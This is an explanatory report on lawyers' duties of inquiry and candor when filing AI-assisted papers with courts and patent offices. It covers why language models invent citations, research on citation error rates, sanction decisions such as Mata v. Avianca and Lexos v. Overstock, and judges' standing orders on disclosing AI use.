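# Professional responsibility rules for AI-assisted filings to courts, patent offices and other government examiners

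## The duties behind a signed filing

Professional responsibility rules set out what lawyers, patent agents and other representatives owe to their clients and to the bodies they appear before. Together with the procedural rules of the court or government office, they make representatives responsible for what their filings say. Many of the procedural rules also bind people who represent themselves. Most of the rules are older than generative AI, but they matter more now because a chatbot can produce a finished-looking legal argument in seconds, and a busy person can sign it without opening any of the sources it cites.

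### What people file, and who reads it

In a lawsuit, the parties file pleadings that state their claims and defences, motions that ask the judge for a ruling, and briefs that argue the law and cite earlier decisions. A patent applicant files a description of an invention with claims that define what the patent would cover, then replies in writing to objections from the examiner, who decides whether to grant the patent. Someone seeking asylum or a visa files forms and evidence, and usually a legal brief if the case goes to appeal.

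The honesty rules are stricter for a filer who has no opponent, because nobody on the other side is checking the papers for mistakes. Examiners usually work in this situation. Patent examiners search earlier publications themselves, but they have little chance of discovering that the applicant sold the invention years ago or left a failed experiment out of the file. An immigration officer who decides a petition on the papers sees mainly what the petitioner sent, although in immigration court a government lawyer argues the other side. Judges also sometimes hear only one party, for instance on an urgent request to freeze assets. Lawyers call such a proceeding ex parte, and the commentary *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* describes the judge there as wholly dependent on the one lawyer present to learn the facts of the case.

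### Four duties, and one bad citation

People who write about AI errors in filings often treat four separate duties as one. The duty to tell the truth forbids statements the filer knows are false. The duty to inquire requires some checking before presenting a paper. The duty to volunteer requires the filer to disclose certain information that hurts the filer's own case. The fourth duty is to answer for the content, no matter who or what drafted it. "Duty of candor" always covers truthfulness and, in some regimes, also covers volunteering information.

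Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent, receives a nonexistent case with a plausible name and page number, and cites it in a signed brief, sincerely believing that it exists. The lawyer has not lied but has failed to inquire, since a search for the case would have taken minutes. The duty to volunteer unfavourable information is not at issue, because the lawyer was not withholding any. The lawyer is still responsible for the citation, because the chatbot's role in the error does not excuse it.

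A week later, the opponent writes that nobody can find the case. A lawyer who then stays silent is no longer merely careless, because the lawyer now knows that the filing contains a false statement to the court.

### Rule 11(b): the duty to inquire

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs papers in civil cases before the US federal trial courts, except the requests and responses parties use to exchange evidence. Under Rule 11(b), anyone who signs, files or submits a paper, or later argues from it, certifies that they have done the required checking. They don't need to say so in writing. A lawyer who relies at a hearing on a brief already on file therefore certifies it again as of that day.

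The certification binds attorneys and people without one. In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc* (1991), the Supreme Court, reading an earlier version of the rule, held a company that had its own lawyers to the same standard when the company itself signed. The filer certifies four things, each to the best of the filer's knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

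- The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Its legal contentions rest on existing law, or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law.
- Its factual contentions have evidence behind them or, if the filer labels them so, probably will after further investigation.
- Its denials of fact have a basis in the evidence or, if the filer labels them so, in a reasonable lack of information.

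A fabricated citation, meaning a reference or quotation that does not exist in the source it names, violates the second item. In Park v. Kim (2024), excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the federal appeals court in New York held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that those authorities exist. It quoted an earlier judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'".

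Apart from its ban on improper purposes, which concerns motive, Rule 11 holds filers to the standard of a reasonable person, so sincere belief does not excuse someone who never checked. A federal court restated this in *Gentry v. Thompson* (2026). The committee that revised the rule in 1993 explained in its notes that it wanted litigants to "stop-and-think", and that an objective test would remove any "empty-head pure-heart" justification for patently frivolous arguments. *Representations to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, part of the US patent office's examination manual, reprints these notes because the office's own certification rule, 37 CFR 11.18, copies Rule 11(b). The same page quotes *Hays v. Sony* (1988), in which an appeals court equated the test with negligence. Under that test, how much a filer must investigate depends on the time available and the chance that more work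 would turn up something important, and the rule "does not require steps that are not cost-justified".

Judges disagree more about whether to punish an honest mistake than about whether it violates the rules. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, reviewed federal decisions on lawyers' AI errors and found that many judges treated even unintentional reliance on fictitious cases as a clear breach of Rule 11, but some declined to sanction it. They differ partly because Rule 11 gives the filer 21 days to withdraw the document when an opponent seeks sanctions, but not when a judge acts unprompted. Some courts therefore require bad faith before imposing sanctions on their own initiative. Rodriguez wants the rule amended to reject that requirement. The argument for keeping it is that a judge who raises the matter alone is both accuser and decider, but this argument is weaker for fabricated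 cases because a court can easily check whether a decision exists.

### Model Rule 3.3: truth and volunteering

The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. They bind lawyers only in states that adopt them, and nearly every state has adopted some version. Model Rule 3.3 covers candor toward a "tribunal", a term that includes courts as well as agencies that decide cases between parties or on a party's application.

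Paragraph (a) prohibits three kinds of knowing conduct. A lawyer may not make a false statement of fact or law to the tribunal, or leave uncorrected a false statement of material fact or law that the lawyer made earlier. A lawyer may not fail to disclose a decision from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows to be directly adverse to the client and that the opponent has not cited. A lawyer also may not offer evidence the lawyer knows to be false. *Candor in Context* recounts that the ban on false statements covered only material ones until 2002, when the drafters dropped that limit, so even a trivial lie now breaches the rule.

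Under paragraph (b), a lawyer who knows that someone is committing fraud connected with the proceeding must take reasonable steps to remedy it, including telling the tribunal if necessary. Under paragraph (c), these obligations last until the proceeding ends and apply even if meeting them reveals a client's confidences. In a one-sided hearing, paragraph (d) requires the lawyer to disclose every material fact the lawyer knows that the tribunal needs for an informed decision, including harmful ones. In ordinary litigation, a lawyer has no general duty to volunteer harmful facts, only adverse legal authority. US patent applicants have a duty comparable to the one in paragraph (d) under 37 CFR 1.56.

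Knowledge under Rule 3.3 means actual knowledge, though under a comment to Nebraska's version of the rule, a disciplinary body may infer it from the circumstances. So the lawyer who cited the invented precedent breaches Rule 11 on the day of filing, but breaches Rule 3.3 only after learning that the precedent is fake and failing to correct the filing. A lawyer who had already been caught filing fabricated cases, and then filed more from the same chatbot without checking them, would have a harder time denying knowledge.

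Some rulemakers now want to close the gap between the two rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to California's Rule 3.3 under which the duty of candor includes verifying that cited authorities exist and that the lawyer has not misstated them or taken them out of context. Carelessness would then count as a failure of candor, which is a more serious mark on a lawyer's record. The Florida Supreme Court went further in 2026. Anyone who signs a paper in Florida's courts now represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Rule 11 requires a reasonable check, but the Florida wording requires the citation to be right, so on its face it would catch a signer who checked carefully and still got one wrong. The court authorised sanctions but did not make them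 compulsory, so judges can spare that person. The Law Reporters reported that a federal magistrate judge, Patty Barksdale, has since asked the federal rules committee to consider something similar nationwide.

### Sanction and discipline

A sanction is a penalty that a judge or office imposes within a proceeding, such as a fine or an order striking a brief. Discipline is action against a practitioner's right to practise, and it ranges from a reprimand to exclusion from the profession. A separate body usually handles discipline under its own procedures. Anyone who files can be sanctioned, including a person without a lawyer, but only licensed practitioners can be disciplined.

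One bad filing can lead to both court sanctions and professional discipline. The law firm Kegler Brown compared two federal appeals courts that sanctioned lawyers over fabricated citations without requiring bad faith. The Sixth Circuit took away the lawyers' fees, removed them from the case and referred them to its chief judge for possible discipline. The Seventh Circuit only admonished a lawyer who accepted responsibility for a smaller number of false citations in a minor part of a brief.

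### Why language models invent citations

A language model learns from a large body of text which words are likely to follow others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed why this training yields false statements even when every training document is true. To write only valid statements, a model must, in effect, be able to tell them from invalid ones, and its rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling them apart. That error rate can fall close to zero for facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but arbitrary facts have no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only this training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The volume and page number of an obscure court decision are also arbitrary, but the form of a citation is regular, so a model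 can easily produce a false citation that looks right.

AI-generated citations to widely cited cases should be more reliable. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for pretraining, the first stage of training, to make a model invent facts that appear repeatedly in its training data, such as references to books and articles.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, which is always more than zero. If a wrong answer instead lost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing would raise the expected score only when *p* exceeded *t*; at *t* = 0.9 the penalty is nine points. A lawyer's incentives look much more like the second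 scheme. Searching a database helps, but when the search finds nothing, guessing still scores better on the usual tests than admitting ignorance.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether AI models pick a legal holding even when none of those offered is right. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a US court opinion and asked which of several holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of them, Demir removed the right holding and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most of the six were small, cheap models, all ran with little or no reasoning, and none could look anything up, so a careful user of a leading system would probably see lower rates.

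The best models now invent citations less often, though the decline has not been steady. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive default ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The false share was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. In the Thai-law tests of *NitiBench+* (2026), 13 commercial models citing statutes from memory almost never invented sections, while some small open models did so in about a fifth of their citations.

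A model can also cite a real source that does not support the point, and in a test on Colombian law this error was far more common than citing a source that does not exist. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covered 5,140 citations by 15 models, of which 1.6% named a provision that does not exist and 45.2% named a real but wrong one. An AI judge classified the citations, and it agreed with a team of human lawyers on 91% of the answers they compared. The best model, GPT-5.4, cited correctly 90.3% of the time. Such errors also reach the courts. Demir cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, and in 933 of them (about 42%) someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

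Under the cost-benefit test of Hays v. Sony, a filer might argue that it is reasonable to do almost no checking when a model almost never invents cases. Park v. Kim requires filers, at minimum, to read each authority they cite. That answers the argument better than requiring a search for the case name would, because reading also reveals when a real case holds something other than what the filing claims.

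### Accountable human oversight

Policymakers often want a human to take responsibility for what an AI system produces. Accountable human oversight is a demanding form of this, in which a named person must check the AI output, is able to check it, and answers for its errors. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case over invented precedents, described lawyers as having a "gatekeeping role" under the existing rules. Those rules impose the duty to check and liability for errors, but they do little to ensure that the person filing is able to check. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers often cannot access commercial legal databases, and that lawyers caught with false citations have blamed a lack of time.

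Four questions are useful for comparing regimes: who is responsible for the text, what checking that person must do, whether anyone must disclose the use of AI, and what happens after a failure. Disclosing the use of AI is separate from certifying that the filing is accurate.

In federal civil cases, Rule 11 and Model Rule 3.3 cover most of the duties behind a signed filing. The person who presents a paper is responsible for it and must first make a reasonable inquiry, which includes reading the sources it cites. Under Rule 11, a court may not fine a represented client for the lawyer's unwarranted legal contentions, so any fine for citing a fabricated case falls on the lawyer. A judge can sanction a lawyer who fails to make a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer can also face discipline for knowingly making a false statement or for breaching another professional rule, such as those on competence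 or supervision. Neither rule requires lawyers to tell the court that AI helped write a paper.

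## Mata v. Avianca and the sanctions that followed

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it because it was filed too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability, allows only two years to sue. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority that a bankruptcy had paused this deadline, and they cited decisions that did not exist. Judges still use Judge Castel's (2023) opinion in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* to measure other lawyers' conduct.

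### Who drafted and who signed

Steven Schwartz had handled the case from the start, but he was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, his colleague of more than 25 years, became the lawyer of record while Schwartz kept doing the legal work. Their firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and believed was a "super search engine". He first prompted it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases. ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts of invented decisions, and Schwartz never had the full text of any of them.

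LoDuca signed the resulting paper on March 1, 2023, under penalty of perjury. He had checked it for flow and grammar but had not read any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither lawyer withdrew the filing that cited the cases. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, saying he was on vacation, but Schwartz was the one going away. Schwartz then collected excerpts from ChatGPT and wrote an affidavit in LoDuca's name, which LoDuca signed under oath without having seen a draft.

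Six of the opinions were fake, and anyone who read the excerpts carefully would have doubted them. *Varghese* begins as a wrongful-death claim and turns into a complaint by a different man whom an airline had refused to board. *Petersen* cites itself as precedent. Schwartz first admitted that ChatGPT had produced the cases on May 25, after the judge ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions.

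Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions.

### What the judge punished

Castel began his opinion by saying there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, precedent in his circuit allowed him to impose them only if he found bad faith. He assessed each lawyer separately and did not attribute one man's knowledge to the other.

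Castel treated LoDuca's March 1 signature as enough to show bad faith because LoDuca had made no inquiry at all, even though he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. A poor inquiry may be merely unreasonable. Castel counted the false vacation story and the blindly signed affidavit as further evidence of bad faith.

Castel based his finding that Schwartz acted in bad faith mainly on what Schwartz did after the first filing. Careless research alone would have been unreasonable but not in bad faith. By late April, however, Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* without finding it, read Avianca's objection, and understood that the judge could not find the cases either. He supplied the excerpts anyway, without disclosing his failed search. Castel applied the doctrine of conscious avoidance, which treats a person as knowing a fact if they were aware that it was highly probable and deliberately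 avoided confirming it. Schwartz's later explanations also counted against him. He swore that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then conceded at the hearing that it had been his research.

Castel came close to penalising silence about AI when he held it against Schwartz that the April affidavit did not mention ChatGPT. But that affidavit answered a direct order to produce the cases, and the omission hid the reason nobody could find them. Castel did not suggest that the lawyers had to disclose their use of ChatGPT when they filed the original brief. He did write that the record would look "quite different" if they had come clean soon after Avianca's reply or his April orders.

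### Johnson v. Dunn: a quick confession and a heavier penalty

Two years later, lawyers who did admit their mistakes received a harsher sanction in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a suit by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner. William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm, drafted two motions about the exchange of evidence. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, which broke firm policy. Cranford looked over the additions for typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, briefly scanned one motion and did not review the other, though his name appeared on both.

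Johnson's lawyers spotted five bad citations. Judge Anna Manasco demanded an explanation on a Friday, and by Monday the opposing lawyers had admitted what happened. She publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them send her order to their clients, to opposing counsel and the judges in all their pending cases, and to every lawyer in their firm.

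Manasco had trouble finding a rule that the lawyers had broken. Rule 11 does not apply to discovery motions, and Alabama's Rule 3.3 required proof that the three knew the citations were false, which nobody had shown. She therefore relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or its equivalent. She held that recklessness as extreme as theirs was equivalent to bad faith.

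That is a looser test than the one Castel applied to Schwartz, who had searched for a particular case and failed to find it. Reeves had only general warnings, from courts and his own firm, that AI invents citations, and Manasco treated those as enough. The change is easier to defend in 2025 than it would have been in early 2023, when Schwartz could at least say he had only just heard of ChatGPT.

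Butler Snow pointed out that the legal propositions in the motions were correct and that real authorities supported them. Manasco called this pure luck. She reasoned that a lighter sanction for that reason would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusion to skip checking their citations.

### Five signatures on one brief

In February 2026 Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026). Lexos had accused the retailer Overstock of infringing patents on changing the image of a website cursor. Overstock asked the judge to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of "cursor image". Sandeep Seth, a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience, drafted Lexos's response while his mother and aunt were gravely ill. He used ChatGPT twice to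 find supporting cases. The second time, he prompted it to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's motion.

Robinson listed eleven problems in the brief. One cited case did not exist, several quotations from real cases were invented, and some real decisions did not support the points they were cited for. In one of those decisions, the appeals court had upheld the exclusion of expert testimony that rested on a wrong definition, which was the opposite of what Lexos needed.

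Seth alone had used AI, but five lawyers had signed. Robinson held that no signer can delegate the duty of reasonable inquiry to a colleague. She then divided the penalties by fault:

- Seth paid $5,000 and lost his permission to appear in the case. He also had to report himself to the disciplinary authorities in the states that license him.
- Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, and Kenneth Kula, a senior colleague, paid $3,000 each. Neither had read the briefs.
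- David Cooper, the Kansas lawyer who filed them, paid $1,000. He had read both briefs but had not checked the citations.
- Michael Doell, the junior associate, paid nothing, although the order publicly admonished him along with the others. Robinson found that his superiors had put him in an untenable position, since they had asked him only for minor edits to a senior lawyer's work.

Robinson did not require bad faith, and she acknowledged that the federal appeals court in New York does. The difference probably matters most for Cooper. Joe and Kula made no inquiry, so Castel's reasoning about LoDuca would have applied to them too. Cooper did read the briefs, and a judge applying Castel's distinction between a poor inquiry and none might not have sanctioned him.

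Joe and Kula argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth of using it. Judge Robinson answered that their breach was signing papers they had not read. They could have avoided it by leaving their names off. However, a lawyer whose name appears on a filing is not always responsible for it. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Manasco released two lawyers whose names appeared under a motion because they had not helped prepare it and nothing showed that they had allowed their signatures to be used. Cranford had added one of the names by mistake.

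Whether judges sanction a firm along with its lawyers has depended partly on which rule they could use. Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, and Castel held Schwartz and LoDuca's firm responsible because he found no such circumstances. Manasco had only her inherent power, so she asked whether Butler Snow itself had acted in bad faith. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required them to check the results, and after the error it paid another firm to verify more than 2,400 citations in past filings. She released Butler Snow without sanctions. If Rule 11 had covered the motions, the firm would have been presumed jointly liable. In a Delaware state case that the Bureau of AI listed in *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), the judge fined the lawyer but not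 the firm.

A supervisor can be at fault without working on the draft. Manasco sanctioned Lunsford partly because he did not routinely check citations or ask anyone else to. Robinson ordered Joe, who manages his firm, to file a certificate describing new procedures. She thought a ban on AI was inadequate without training, enforcement or verification, particularly for a firm that files briefs with outside lawyers whom the ban does not bind.

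### Local counsel

Federal courts often allow a lawyer from another state to take part in a single case if a lawyer admitted in that court, called local counsel, also joins it. The arrangement can become a formality in which local counsel receives a finished brief, signs it and files it.

Robinson refused to treat it as one. In her court, visiting lawyers cannot file papers electronically, and a local rule requires the Kansas lawyer to sign and participate meaningfully. Judges tend to trust a filing more when a lawyer they know has signed it, so she considered Cooper's check especially important.

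A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a ruling that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules through a brief with false AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but did not fine the local counsel, who explained that he had received the brief at the last minute and still accepted responsibility for its errors. Cooper similarly received the Lexos drafts on the day they were due and accepted responsibility.

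A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania also ordered only the drafting lawyer, not her local co-counsel, to pay a New York organisation for lawyers in her field. Both lawyers had to send the ruling and their updated AI policies to lawyers' organisations.

The argument for leniency toward a lawyer who signs someone else's brief is that the drafter caused the error and had the best chance to catch it. Fining a lawyer who admits the mistake may also make others less willing to admit theirs. But receiving a brief too late to check it is a weaker excuse than it seems, because the lawyer can ask the court for an extension or decline to sign. If courts accept that excuse, local counsel have little reason to insist on earlier drafts.

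### What an early admission is worth

Castel's remark about coming clean suggested that honesty after an error might spare a lawyer sanctions, and in some cases it has. In August 2026 Choe-Groves, in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, declined to sanction a lawyer who had drafted part of a patent brief with an AI system called Strongsuit. He had skipped a one-page section while editing, so the brief proposed a definition that his client had never advanced. He told his opponents when he found the errors, and the parties then told the court. The judge contrasted his candor with the conduct of the lawyers in *Mata*, although his opponents had wasted time answering arguments that he later withdrew. His errors were also easier to excuse because the brief contained no invented cases.

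According to Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026), a magistrate judge in San Jose declined to sanction a lawyer for citing an allegedly invented case because she had promptly corrected the brief and assured the court that her firm had acted to prevent a repeat. The judge did sanction the lawyer and her client for cancelling a deposition at the last minute.

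Denying the misuse of AI can count against lawyers. *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the American Inns of Court, describes the Ader case, in which defence counsel at first denied using unvetted AI and later conceded it. The court ordered both the lawyers and their clients to pay the plaintiff's costs and fees from the delay.

In most of these cases, though, an admission reduces the penalty without removing it. Seth's side asked to correct the brief eight days after Overstock exposed the errors, and he was still fined $5,000. The proposed correction would also have strengthened Lexos's arguments with new text and a new citation, so Robinson allowed only deletions, which left the brief with three case citations. Seth also told her that humans had written about 95% of the original, which she took as a sign that he did not grasp how serious the error was.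 Cooper benefited more, because Robinson gave heavy weight to his admission that he had a duty to check and to his decision to stop sponsoring visiting lawyers for a year. Joe and Kula expressed no remorse.

The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* confessed faster than Seth and apologised repeatedly. Judge Manasco weighed this and the clean results of the firm's review when she decided not to suspend them, but she still removed them from the case. Admitting an error helps most when the lawyer finds it before the opponent does. After that, admission mainly keeps the lawyer from adding dishonesty to carelessness.

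Judges also disagree about how much weight to give a lawyer's promise to stop using AI. Law360's *Conn. Atty Sanctioned For Another Case Of AI Misuse* (2026) reports that David Stich, a solo practitioner in Connecticut, vowed never to use generative AI in his practice again. The vow counted in his favour, and the judge ordered three hours of training and a public account of what he had learned instead of a fine. Seth similarly promised never to use AI to find case law, but Robinson called this insufficient. In her view, his mistakes were using a tool he did not understand and not checking its output, and a promise to avoid AI does not establish a habit of checking.

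### Whether fines deter

Castel, Manasco and Robinson all aimed for a penalty no heavier than deterrence requires, but they disagreed about how heavy that is. Castel thought $5,000 was enough, given the publicity and the lawyers' evident remorse. Manasco gave publicity no weight. She reviewed earlier AI cases, in which most fines ran from $500 to $5,000, and concluded that there would be fewer such cases if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers. She also noted that a fine has little effect when the client knows of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer. The Alabama Attorney General's office had told her that Lunsford remained its counsel of choice.

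A growing number of cases is weak evidence that fines fail. Lawyers have been using AI more over the same period, and opponents have learned to look for its errors, so the number might have grown faster without fines. Treating new cases as a sign of failure would also count against Manasco's approach, since fake citations did not stop after her order.

Repeat offenders are better evidence of whether fines deter lawyers. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc*, Judge Scott (2026) ordered the lawyer Raja Rajan to pay $5,000 and take further training for misusing AI. Law360 reported in *Pa. Atty Sanctioned Over Bogus Citations* (2026) that he had already paid a $2,500 penalty for the same kind of conduct. The first fine did not deter Rajan, but his case does not show how many other lawyers changed their habits after a first fine, or after reading about someone else's.

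Lawyers also cite invented cases for different reasons. Seth said he was a novice who had not understood that ChatGPT invents cases. A larger fine cannot deter someone who does not know about the risk, but training might have helped him. Reeves had read the warnings and had access to good research databases, but used ChatGPT anyway. For a lawyer like that, the size of the penalty and the chance of being caught matter more.

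Some judges have responded with heavier penalties. ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions* (2026) mentions a $13,000 fine in California and a $24,400 sanction in Puerto Rico over filings with at least 55 erroneous or nonexistent citations. Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Ohio held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline.

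Lawyers sometimes face consequences more serious than the fine. Duane Morris's *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a California class action in which the magistrate judge fined the plaintiff's lawyer only $250 but also found him inadequate to represent the class, and the settlement stalled. Butler Snow paid no sanction but bore the cost of a review by 28 outside lawyers.

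Deterrence also depends on detection, and in *Mata*, *Johnson* and *Lexos* the opposing lawyers found the errors first. Robinson did not learn of the errors in her own case until months after Overstock had pointed them out in a reply brief. Patent examiners usually have no opposing lawyer to find errors for them, so a patent filer who skips the checking is less likely to be caught.

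## Standing orders that require certification or disclosure of AI use

Courts can sanction a lawyer for a false citation only after it has wasted someone's time, so some judges try to prevent the error with a standing order, an instruction that applies to every case before them. Judge Brantley Starr of the federal trial court for the Northern District of Texas issued the first one on generative AI on May 30, 2023, three days after the *New York Times* reported on the *Mata* filing and before Judge Castel penalised the lawyers. Three more judges had issued orders on AI by June 8.

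An order can require the filer to certify that someone has checked or will check the filing, to disclose that AI helped prepare it, or both.

### What the first orders required

*Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) quotes the four early orders at length. Maura Grossman and Daniel Brown teach computer science at the University of Waterloo, and Paul Grimm is a retired federal trial judge.

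| Judge and court | What triggers the duty | Which AI | What the filer must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starr, Northern District of Texas | Appearing in a case | Generative | Either that generative AI will draft no part of any filing, or that a human will check what it drafts against print reporters or traditional legal databases |
| Baylson, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Using AI "in any way" to prepare a paper | Any | That the filer used AI, and that someone has verified every citation to the law or the record |
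| Fuentes, Northern District of Illinois | Using AI for legal research or drafting | Generative | Which tool the filer used, and how |
| Vaden, Court of International Trade | Submitting text that AI helped to draft | Generative, prompted in ordinary language | Which program drafted which passages, and that using it gave no confidential business information to unauthorised parties |

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* shows that Starr's order at first bound only lawyers. He later extended it to people representing themselves. They had to file the certificate when they first appeared in a case, perhaps months before writing a brief. The wording does not clearly require them to say whether they plan to use AI, because a lawyer could sign the either-or sentence without choosing an option. They also had to confirm that they had read Starr's requirements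 and would answer under Rule 11 for whatever they signed. That confirmation helps show that they had actual notice of the requirements. Under Rule 83 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may not punish someone for breaching a judge's individual requirement without such notice.

The order covers language that AI drafts, so it doesn't seem to cover a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents and then writes every sentence personally, even though invented precedents are the main danger.

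Judge Michael Baylson's order covers AI used at any stage. The official text, *Standing Order Re* (Baylson, 2023), is a single sentence that does not define AI, so spelling correction and the ranking of results in a legal database both arguably count. Borella (2023), on the blog Patent Docs, called the order too broad, while Baylson has said that he is "not banning AI", according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The certification requirement is narrower than the disclosure requirement because it covers only citations. A filer might think a citation "accurate" if the case exists and the page number is right, even if the case does not support the point.

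Judge Stephen Vaden was mainly worried about confidentiality. Parties in his court often hold competitors' business data under court protection, and he reasoned that a lawyer who pastes that data into a chatbot may be disclosing it to an outside company. Under his order, after a filer discloses AI use, any other party may ask the court for any relief the facts justify.

Later orders combine these elements. Judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, in the District of Colorado, requires a certificate with every filing, signed by everyone who helped to draft it, whether or not they used AI. It also requires someone to check AI-drafted language, even if a person edited it afterwards. A certificate like that might have helped in the *Lexos* case, where two senior lawyers said they had no reason to suspect their colleague of using ChatGPT. The colleague would have had to disclose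 this or sign a false statement.

### Bans and reminders

Few judges prohibit AI. Judge Michael Newman of the Southern District of Ohio did, with an exception for information from legal search engines, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). The judges of the Western District of North Carolina required a certificate with each brief stating that AI had not helped prepare it, according to Law360. Another sort of ban covers live advocacy, where nobody can check an answer before the judge hears it. *Judge blasts lawyer for using AI to guide responses during hearing* (Bilyk, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Judge Nancy Rosenstengel, who sits in southern Illinois, had barred lawyers from using generative AI to guide their arguments during a hearing or trial.

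A ban on AI in written work is harder to enforce. A judge cannot reliably tell which paragraphs a model wrote, and Grossman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a detection tool wrongly attributed essays by non-native English speakers to AI. Newman's exception also becomes harder to apply as legal search engines add generative features. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* reported in early 2026 that the Texas Supreme Court was to discuss a complete ban, while the Illinois Supreme Court had expressly permitted AI with safeguards.

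Other judges only remind filers of duties they already have. Ballard Spahr gives Judge Iain Johnston in Illinois as an example, and the chief judge of a Texas federal court issued a similar general order in May 2025. The District of Kansas' *Standing Order 26-01 Use of AI* (2026) goes further. It reserves the court's power to demand, in any case, a sworn statement that names the AI tool, identifies the passages it generated and certifies that the filer personally checked each authority. This limits the paperwork to cases where a judge sees a reason for it, but warns fewer people in advance.

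### The Fifth Circuit's proposed rule

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed adding a certification requirement to its rules. At least 14 federal trial courts had some kind of AI rule by then, but no appeals court had considered one, according to LawNext's *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court* (2023). The proposed Rule 32.3, which The Volokh Conspiracy published, would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had used no generative AI program in drafting, or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy, "including all citations and legal analysis", and had approved it. The court could have struck the document and sanctioned the signer for a material misrepresentation in the certificate.

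The public comments were mostly hostile. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reported that more than a dozen lawyers called the rule unnecessary or ambiguous, or feared that it would discourage colleagues from using helpful tools. Fifth Circuit (2024) records list a submission from Xavier Rodriguez, a sitting federal trial judge, on behalf of himself and Grossman. An article in The Texas Lawbook warned of "satellite litigation", meaning disputes over the certificate rather than the case. An opponent who suspects that a lawyer used a writing assistant could attack the certificate even if the brief contains no mistake. Law360 reported that some lawyers thought the proposal too weak.

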